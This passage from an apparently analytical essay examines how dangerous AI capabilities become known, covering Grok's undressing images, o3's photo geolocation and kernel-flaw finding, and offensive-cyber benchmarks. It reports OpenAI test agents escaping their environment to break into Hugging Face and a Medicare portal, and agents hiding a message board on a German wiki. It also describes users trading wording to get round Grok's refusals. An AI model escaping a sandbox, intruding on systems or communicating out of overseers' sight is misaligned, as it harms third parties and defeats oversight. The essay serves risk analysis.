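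The trend had also begun before either event. The Quint found users making such requests from 17 December and hundreds of them by 30 December. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had generated from 25 December to 1 January. Six of those eight days came before Musk's posts, but the number of images jumped on 31 December, so much of the sample may come from the last two days.

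The two causes probably multiplied each other's effects. The number of requests is roughly the number of people who know of the trick times the share who try it. If Musk's posts made seven times as many people aware of it and the one-click feature doubled the share who tried, requests would rise 14-fold, as the number of images did. But the rise would be the same if the posts doubled awareness and the feature made people seven times as likely to try. The two effects would be easier to tell apart if X had introduced the feature in some countries a week before others.

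The evidence that users copied one another is stronger. The Centre for Information Resilience collected 1,625 requests for abusive images in a single day in January, and its report *Grok'd* found that more than half used similar or repeated wording. The Quint reports that screenshots of successful requests circulated on X and that users traded wording on Reddit and Discord. When Grok began to refuse some requests, they discussed how to get around the refusals.

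### What the restrictions achieved

X's first restriction came eight days after Musk's posts and six days after the peak in requests. At the rate the New York Times estimated, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. Conger and colleagues write that limiting image generation to paying users cut the number of images significantly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective", since anyone willing to pay could keep making the images.

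The second restriction, which also applied to paying users, barred Grok's account on X from altering images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, in any country. X also promised to stop Grok from generating such images from scratch where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexual images in private, where outsiders could not count them.

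Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. They examined 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of them as containing sexualised images of real people that a user had explicitly requested, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of all the conversations examined. In 57 of these cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented.

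The shares of sexualised images before and after the restrictions, 65% and 3%, aren't directly comparable, because CCDH counted almost any picture of a person in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and an answer that complied with it. But images of every kind had become rarer. At least a quarter of the messages to Grok that Bouchaud collected around the New Year asked for an image, while in the later study Grok produced one in only about 2.5% of conversations. These measures don't match exactly either, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the restrictions worked fairly well on X itself.

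Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases of remaining abuse, so X could have removed a good part of it by suspending a few accounts.

Regulators were much slower than X. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the case as still open in October. Vergnolle wrote in December that the EU's investigation was also unfinished. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect on 2 December, which was 336 days after Musk's posts. Such laws may deter the next company, but in January only X could have stopped the images in time.

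### Finding where someone took a photograph

OpenAI released the models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The next day Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, removed the location data from a photograph, asked o3 to "geoguess this" and posted the result, which The Statesman reproduced. Other users soon did the same with street views and restaurant menus.

PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) found that the model correctly located five of eight photographs, but wrongly placed one from Birmingham in the north of England. The programmer Simon Willison switched off ChatGPT's memory before his test in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), because the model would otherwise use information about him from earlier conversations. Some of the impressive examples online may have relied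 on such information.

Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, where people guess locations from street images, ran a more careful comparison of his own guesses with o3's. According to Willison's (2025) summary, o3 made the better guess in only two of five rounds but won narrowly on total score. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 flagged a mismatch between coordinates in Bangkok and a picture of a coffee-growing region in the Andes.

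OpenAI had warned about this kind of ability in 2023. In its system card for GPT-4 with vision, a document describing the model's risks, it said that the model could help find people who did not want their location known, though it usually could not narrow a location beyond the city. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini did not discuss the subject, although these models could enlarge parts of an image and search the web. Subjectline's *ChatGPT Can Now Guess the Location of Photos With Stunning Accuracy* (2025) observed that the capability had "been around for a while" but that o3 could make it popular. The posts were therefore mostly what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

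PetaPixel, citing TechCrunch, warned that someone could use the model to work out a person's whereabouts from an Instagram story. The April coverage gave no example of a stalker who had done this, but that is weak evidence of safety. Anyone could see and count the abuse on X, whereas a stalker questions ChatGPT in private, and the victim would probably never learn how the stalker had found the address.

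OpenAI kept the feature. It told TechCrunch that the feature had uses such as emergency response, and that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information. When OpenAI later released GPT-5, it removed the option to choose some of its older models, for reasons unrelated to the feature. The newer GPT-5 models were worse at locating photographs than their predecessors in tests by the research group Bellingcat, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But by then Google's AI Mode did better than the older OpenAI models, so users could switch to that instead.

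### A flaw in the Linux kernel

On 22 May 2025, 36 days after the release of o3, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. He had used the model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in the part that shares files over a network. He used o3 on its own, without the additional software that lets a model run tools or work through a task in stages.

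Finding the flaw required the model to reason about several simultaneous connections, one of which could release a piece of memory while another was still using it. Heelan, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that he knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding this kind of flaw.

Most attempts failed. Heelan first tested o3 on a similar flaw that he had already found by hand, and it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, according to a post collected by Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899*. It found the new flaw in about 1 in 50 runs, according to a summary reproduced by CIRCL (2025), a Luxembourg centre for responding to computer incidents. False reports outnumbered correct ones, and someone had to weed them out.

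A low success rate does not protect anyone for long when an attempt costs little. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 28 runs for the flaw Heelan already knew and 114 for the new one. A developer who tested o3 only once on the known flaw would have had a 92% chance of missing the ability.

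The maintainers had fixed the new flaw before Heelan published his post, which linked to the patch. Linuxiac's *ChatGPT's o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* also reported that the patch was available. Computers without the patch were still exposed, as they are whenever researchers disclose a flaw in the usual way.

Heelan's post also showed readers that o3, a model on general sale, could find such flaws, and roughly how to ask it. Patching the flaw cannot undo that disclosure. Heelan behaved well by the standard of the embargo customary in software security, which covers the particular flaw. But nobody had given the maintainers of other programs time to search their own code before attackers learned that o3 was worth trying.

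### The case for showing it in public

People who favour public demonstrations argue that a company has little reason to advertise the dangers of a product it sells. Users who show what a model can do warn everyone else, embarrass the company into fixing the problem, and let outsiders check the company's claims about the model.

The argument that posts inform the public is strongest for photo location, because everyone who puts pictures online needs the warning and a confidential one could not reach them. Once they knew, they could stop posting photos from home or wait until they had left a place before posting, although they could not take back every picture already in circulation.

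Knowing what Grok could do was much less useful to the people it harmed. Vicens and Satter report that Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini in the picture. A woman who had read about the trend could have avoided this only by keeping her photographs off X.

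Grok provides the best example of publicity leading to a fix. The warning that Vicens and Satter's expert described had not prevented the abuse, but two weeks of public outrage led to two restrictions. Before X announced the broader restriction, India had demanded a report on what X was doing, Indonesia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. But the pressure came from governments, victims and journalists, none of whom needed to publish a working method. Bouchaud documented the worst images for the AI Forensics report and chose not to republish them. A researcher could have shown the danger in November with a photograph of a consenting volunteer.

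Given its response to the earlier warning, X probably would not have acted on such a report. This is the strongest argument for going public when a company does not listen. The argument applies less well to Heelan's finding, because the maintainers heard about the flaw and fixed it before he published his post.

Public evidence also helps to test what companies say. Vergnolle quotes an X report that classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", which is hard to reconcile with the images that CCDH and Bouchaud found. According to The Quint, Musk said he had seen "literally zero" nude images of minors. The samples show that his statement described the problem poorly, but they don't strictly refute it, because he spoke only of what he had seen and the 30 images of scantily dressed young women and girls that Bouchaud identified by hand mostly showed bikinis or transparent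 clothes.

The correction was smaller for o3. OpenAI had judged at release that the model fell below its "High" risk level in cybersecurity. An expert finding one flaw after dozens of runs does not prove that judgement wrong, but it gives outsiders a more concrete idea of what a model below that level can do.

Posts can also mislead. If an ability works once in 50 attempts and 1,000 people try it once each, about 20 will have something impressive to show, and the other 980 will probably post nothing. Defenders who see only the 20 successes may spend time and money on a weak threat. A post that includes the failures, as Heelan's did, gives them a much better idea of how strong the ability is. Attackers can also learn from it to run the same request a hundred times.

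## What incidents, official warnings and silence reveal

A capability can become known even if nobody leaks it or deliberately demonstrates it. An attack may leave traces that the victim can study, officials may warn of a danger without giving their evidence, or researchers may suddenly stop publishing. Outsiders then have to infer the capability from incomplete clues and can easily get it wrong.

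### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that AI agents had broken into part of its network. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks through software tools. These agents had run the attack from start to finish and left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered them. It might have been an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated.

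Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the models escaped their closed environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
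|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and reports a flaw to its maker, JFrog | OpenAI's security staff and JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects them that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Everyone, but not whose models did it |
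| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI still does not suspect its own models |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects an alert from the day before with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | Everyone |

OpenAI had far better evidence than any outsider but still wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer. It has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

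Between 16 and 21 July, a reader could reasonably have concluded that criminals already had access to such a capability. OpenAI's announcement corrected this. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, but with safeguards that OpenAI had removed for the test. The other, which did most of the work in the test, had never been available outside the company. The announcement made attackers more certain that the capability existed without bringing them any closer to using it. It did, however, give them a better reason to try to defeat the safeguards.

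They also learned that OpenAI had a stronger, unreleased model. The first announcement called it a "pre-release" model, which suggested that customers would soon have it. A week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that the company had since deactivated it.

According to the technical report, the agents also shared discoveries and divided up the work, so they achieved more than any one of them could have alone. OpenAI expects attackers to copy this arrangement. It is probably the most useful idea they could take from the incident, but many would have thought of it anyway, because developers already sell systems in which several agents cooperate.

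Hugging Face reported in its first post that the safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its staff when they tried to analyse the attack, because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

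An earlier break-in by an OpenAI agent stayed secret for more than three months. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. It got into a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

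OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. The company told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

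Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it a month earlier. The government said the agent had seen no personal information.

The delay did little to hide the capability from attackers, since the whole industry was discussing Hugging Face by late July. But the government lost time it could have used to fix a flaw that anyone could have exploited without a password. The breach was also weaker evidence of what AI can do, because getting into a poorly protected system reveals little about the intruder's skill. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not particularly high.

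### What public tests had already shown

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argued in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that public tests had given good reason to expect such an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several days. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

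Even the escape had a precedent, as the institute had previously described a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the testing system.

Epoch AI wrote this with hindsight and acknowledges that the details were hard to predict. But its main point holds up well, because the test results it cites were published before the attack. A careful attacker who read them already knew that the capability existed and roughly how strong it was.

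The tests did not show whether the models would succeed against a real company with staff and alarms. The Hugging Face incident partly resolved this, as the agents got far into a working platform over a weekend before its defenders detected and stopped them. News of the incident also reached people who never read benchmark reports, which makes it an attention hazard as well as new evidence.

The tests also did not establish when attackers would get access. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months before it. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were so far above the earlier trend that this lag is a poor guide to when open-weight models will match them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote only that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon" reach comparable capabilities.

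### A memo about biological weapons

The best-known case of a warning that drew an enemy's attention involves al-Qaeda. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that had apparently come from the office of Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief. He described their contents in *Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (The Atlantic, 2004).

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote to Atef about chemical and biological weapons. He said that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

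Some researchers suspect that he had the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

Al-Zawahiri's account deserves some doubt. He was urging a colleague to start a programme, and saying that the enemy feared such weapons would have helped his case. Al-Qaeda's committee for weapons of mass destruction also dated from the early 1990s, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The warnings may have revived an existing interest rather than created one.

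Al-Zawahiri seems to have been struck by the warnings' claim that biological weapons were easy to make, rather than by the weapons' danger, which everyone already knew about. He himself noted that states had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War.

That claim proved wrong for al-Qaeda. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Its first scientist failed to get the material he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. The US-led invasion of October 2001 then forced his successor to abandon the laboratory. In the timing model, the warnings may have brought forward *a*, the date of awareness, but *g*, the time needed to get access, was longer than the group had. A warning about an AI model that does the difficult work itself could have much worse results.

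### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would soon transform hacking. In the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published by the NSA, they expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's predictions and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster and replace unsupported software, noting that these steps "are not new".

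An attacker could have learned very little from the agencies' statement. It named no model and described no technique, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview eleven weeks earlier. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* points out that it cited no secret sources and largely repeated what public experts had been saying for months. Like the warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri, the statement did mention ease, saying that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". But it also said that attackers were already using AI, so the people most likely to act on this hardly needed to be told.

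The intelligence agencies' agreement may itself have been useful evidence, because the five governments do not share a company's motive to exaggerate its model's abilities to gain customers. An attacker who had dismissed Anthropic's claims as marketing might have reconsidered after reading the agencies' statement. However, the agencies have their own reasons to stress danger, so readers can also discount what they say.

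Press coverage made the warning sound more specific than it was. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 to be widely available within the year, and Quartz said twelve months. The agencies' statement does not include the model's name or that deadline.

Governments' actions probably revealed more than their statements. Quartz reports that the US cyber agency CISA cut federal agencies' deadline for fixing critical flaws to 72 hours, and that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most capable models. Such measures are expensive and unpopular, so they are better evidence of concern than a press release. But they can still mislead people about the capability. According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what the report behind the restrictions on Fable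 5 described.

Defenders had difficulty knowing where to start. The head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre signed the statement three days after the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The advice to disconnect exposed systems was sound, and the government closed the portal once it knew. But the statement gave Services Australia no way to know that it should check that website before thousands of others.

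### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak announced that uranium nuclei can split without an outside trigger. The discovery was important, but Western scientists did not respond. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, attributes their silence to a wish not to reveal secret work on the bomb.

Two years later Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign physics journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

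He was right about the journals. In November 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett, then advising the British government, had sent the Royal Society four papers on uranium fission with a note saying they could not be published because of secrecy. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) describes their rediscovery more than six decades later.

Soviet scientists knew that a bomb might be possible before Flyorov noticed the silence. In February 1941, Maslov's *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* made the case for military research to the defence commissar, drawing largely on papers that foreign scientists had published openly. Flyorov learned from the silence that other governments took the idea seriously enough to hide it, which those papers could not have shown him.

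The lack of fission papers was a conspicuous clue to Flyorov because the research became secret only after much of it had been published. When the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi in 1939 to keep fission research quiet, Fermi answered "Nuts!", and physicists went on publishing. Papers on fission filled the journals before they disappeared.

The influence of Flyorov's letter is harder to establish. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* attributes the revival of Soviet research to intelligence reports about work in Germany, Britain and the United States. According to Scientific Russia, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943 once intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. His government wanted evidence from spies, even though silence had been enough to convince him.

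### When an AI company goes quiet

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains how much silence can reveal. Let *C* mean that a company has a dangerous new capability and *S* that it is silent on a subject it usually discusses. Then

odds of *C* after the silence = odds of *C* before × P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | not *C*)

The last fraction is how often companies with such a capability go quiet, divided by how often other companies do. In Flyorov's case it was large but not enormous, because the war had also given physicists other work and interrupted publishing.

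Suppose, using invented figures, that a company normally publishes hacking scores with its new models but leaves them out for 60% of models with a dangerous new ability and 5% of the rest. Outsiders think that 10% of new models have such an ability. If the company releases its next model without scores, the probability that it has one rises from 10% to 57%. A spy would then have a better idea of where to look, but would not learn how strong the ability is or how to get it.

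A company can avoid giving this clue by following the same rule whatever the result. If it held back every model's scores for three months, their absence would leave the estimate at 10%. Holding back only the alarming scores is the worst policy for secrecy. But delaying every score would also keep reassuring results from defenders for three months.

Most corporate silence is much weaker evidence than the silence in this example. After its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI gave few details for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. A company may say this little because it is hiding something worse, but also because it is still investigating or its lawyers want to see every sentence. OpenAI also waited until 28 July to name the flawed product in its test environment, and by then JFrog had released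 fixes.

Outsiders also learn nothing from silence if they don't expect to hear anything. In early September 2026 outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites the researchers' view that OpenAI had known by June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks.

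The researchers found this in what the agents had left on a public website, rather than deducing it from OpenAI's silence. Even a company that withholds its test results cannot take back traces left on other people's computers. An attacker could have found the same pages earlier and told nobody.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers' report and promised rules for disclosing such behaviour. If it keeps to them, defenders will hear about it sooner. Outsiders will also be able to infer more from OpenAI's silence, because they will know what it would normally disclose.

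### How much detail helps

General warnings can persuade a board to spend money on security, but they rarely specify which steps technical staff should take. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued advice on the lessons of the Hugging Face attack. Most of it concerned organisations that wanted to use AI agents safely. By then the flaw in the Medicare portal was at least five weeks old, and the government did not know about it.

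OpenAI's email in September identified the system and the weakness, and Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days, even though the message went unread for a day and a half. This comparison is a little unfair to general warnings, because if the Five Eyes statement led another agency to close a vulnerable website in July, nobody would have heard of the attack that this prevented.

Still, a public warning could be much more specific than that statement without helping attackers much. Officials could say which kinds of system are most exposed, how the model performed against a defended network, roughly when attackers are likely to have access, and which step defenders should take first. Hospital managers could use such a warning to plan, and although attackers would learn some of the same facts, they wouldn't learn how to carry out an attack. Officials should be more careful with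 claims that something is cheap or easy, given what drew al-Zawahiri's attention. They should include such claims only if defenders would otherwise prepare for the wrong kind of attacker.

Detail helps attackers substantially once they can use it to repeat the result on systems that nobody has fixed, so the date of publication matters as much as the content. Hugging Face had closed the holes in its own systems by the time it published a 23-page technical account of the attack in late July. Willison wrote that the account "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". Elastic, which sells security software, used it to list the alarms that would detect each stage of the attack. Elastic has an interest in showing that its product works, but it could not have made that list from a warning that AI was getting better at hacking.

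Some attackers probably studied the account as well, and organisations with similar weaknesses may not have read it. The risk to those organisations shrinks as they install updates. But updates don't protect against instructions for drawing a dangerous ability out of an open-weight model, so a public warning should omit them even after defenders have had months to prepare.

In biology, a warning needs much less detail to be dangerous. If officials announce which toxin a DNA-screening system fails to recognise, they tell an attacker what to order. Only a few screening firms can correct the fault, and they need the toxin's name to do so, but the public has no use for it.

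## How quickly attackers act on what they learn

A leak or a warning leaves defenders with less time only if attackers use it before they get the capability some other way. For hacking, there is now fairly good evidence on how soon other models catch up, and security companies keep detailed records of how quickly attackers exploit newly published flaws. There is much less evidence on what criminals do when they hear of a new AI model.

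### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

On 30 April 2026, 35 days after the Mythos leak, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about level with Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the scores. On the "expert" tasks, the hardest of AISI's separate security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were well behind, at 52.4% and 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT, while only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos.

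AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved before Anthropic finished work on the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer checkpoint, which completed the same simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI now reported that GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

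With only ten attempts, luck alone would put one of two equally good models at least three successes ahead about one time in four. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, is better evidence. It puts the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, though the uncertainty is large (3 to 13 months for Mythos, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5). According to Epoch AI, many people thought the models were equal because some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

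So by the end of April OpenAI had probably matched the version of Mythos that AISI first tested, but not the one Anthropic's partners were using. It had caught up by July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol got further through the network attack in AISI's tests than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. OpenAI was selling the model by then, with safeguards against such use.

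### Parallel work rather than copying

OpenAI could hardly have produced GPT-5.5 in response to the leak. Thirty-five days is too short to plan, train and test a leading model, and the leaked draft did not explain how Anthropic had trained Mythos. Axios reported on 7 April, 12 days after the leak, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. OpenAI also couldn't have distilled Mythos without access to it.

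The two companies were more likely working towards the same thing. AISI regards the new hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which every leading developer wants. Progress was already fast before either model appeared. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Someone who followed that trend would have expected several companies to reach a given level around the same time.

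OpenAI may still have learned something from its rival. Employees move between the companies and talk to each other, and OpenAI may have released GPT-5.5 sooner, or presented the model's hacking ability differently, because of the news about Mythos. But an attacker waiting for a model like Mythos would have had GPT-5.5 at about the same time without the leak.

Copying may matter more for companies further behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weak hacking results of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to a US official's accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Those results are weak evidence of distillation. A distilled model could well be good at the tasks its developer asked the original model about and poor at others, but a company with less computing power or experience might produce the same pattern without copying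 anyone.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

OpenAI can close the account of a criminal who uses GPT-5.5, but nobody can cut off an open-weight model on a private computer. A cautious attacker therefore cares most about when an open-weight model becomes good enough.

AISI published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest were meant for people with at least ten years' experience. The staff then matched each open-weight model with an older closed model that had a similar score and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek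 V4-Pro was five months behind the model it matched.

In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded from the two tests that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI considers the network result the weaker of the two because AISI has only a few such simulations, and they lack active defenders. It did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the lag behind those two could be longer.

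A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is *L* months behind can manage tasks

2^(−*L*/4.7)

times as long as the leader's. With a lag of four months this is 55%, and with seven months 36%.

Lower prices partly make up for the difference. AISI calculated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although a real company would probably notice long before the seventieth.

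Estimates also vary with the choice of test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across cyber, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK and US government institutes, AISI and CAISI, tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, less than four months after AISI first saw a model do so.

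Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. In a test with 41 flaws from the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Mythos Preview had also improved most over earlier models in this ability, so in July open-weight models still lacked the part of Mythos Preview's skill that had caused the most alarm.

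Other tests showed open-weight models improving quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on a set of long attack scenarios from the testing company Irregular. Leading closed models solved some of the scenarios early in 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 also solved some, though far less reliably than the best closed models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model because of the danger of cyberattacks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had set out to make a model that was better at programming, and the result was also very good at finding security flaws.

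Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's hacking ability. Even so, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has "broadly held", while the models that anyone can download have become more capable.

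Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had probably also reached Mythos Preview's level by then, 211 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 223 days after the leak.

The lag is shorter in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it was 64 days behind the closed models that the public could use. He noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that restricts its best model therefore has a longer lead than such comparisons suggest.

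### What attackers do when a software flaw becomes public

When a software flaw becomes public, attackers and defenders learn of it on the same day, and security companies can count the attacks before and after. *Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, 2012) used records of which files had been on 11 million computers protected by the security company Symantec, and when. The researchers could therefore look up when a file that experts later recognised as an attack had first appeared.

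A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The simplest explanation is that many attackers learned of the flaws from the disclosure. But the counts also include attacks by people who already knew of a flaw and had used it sparingly, since each attack might reveal it, until disclosure removed that reason for restraint. The number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw also rose at least 183-fold, which suggests that new attackers had joined in, although a single group can generate variants automatically.

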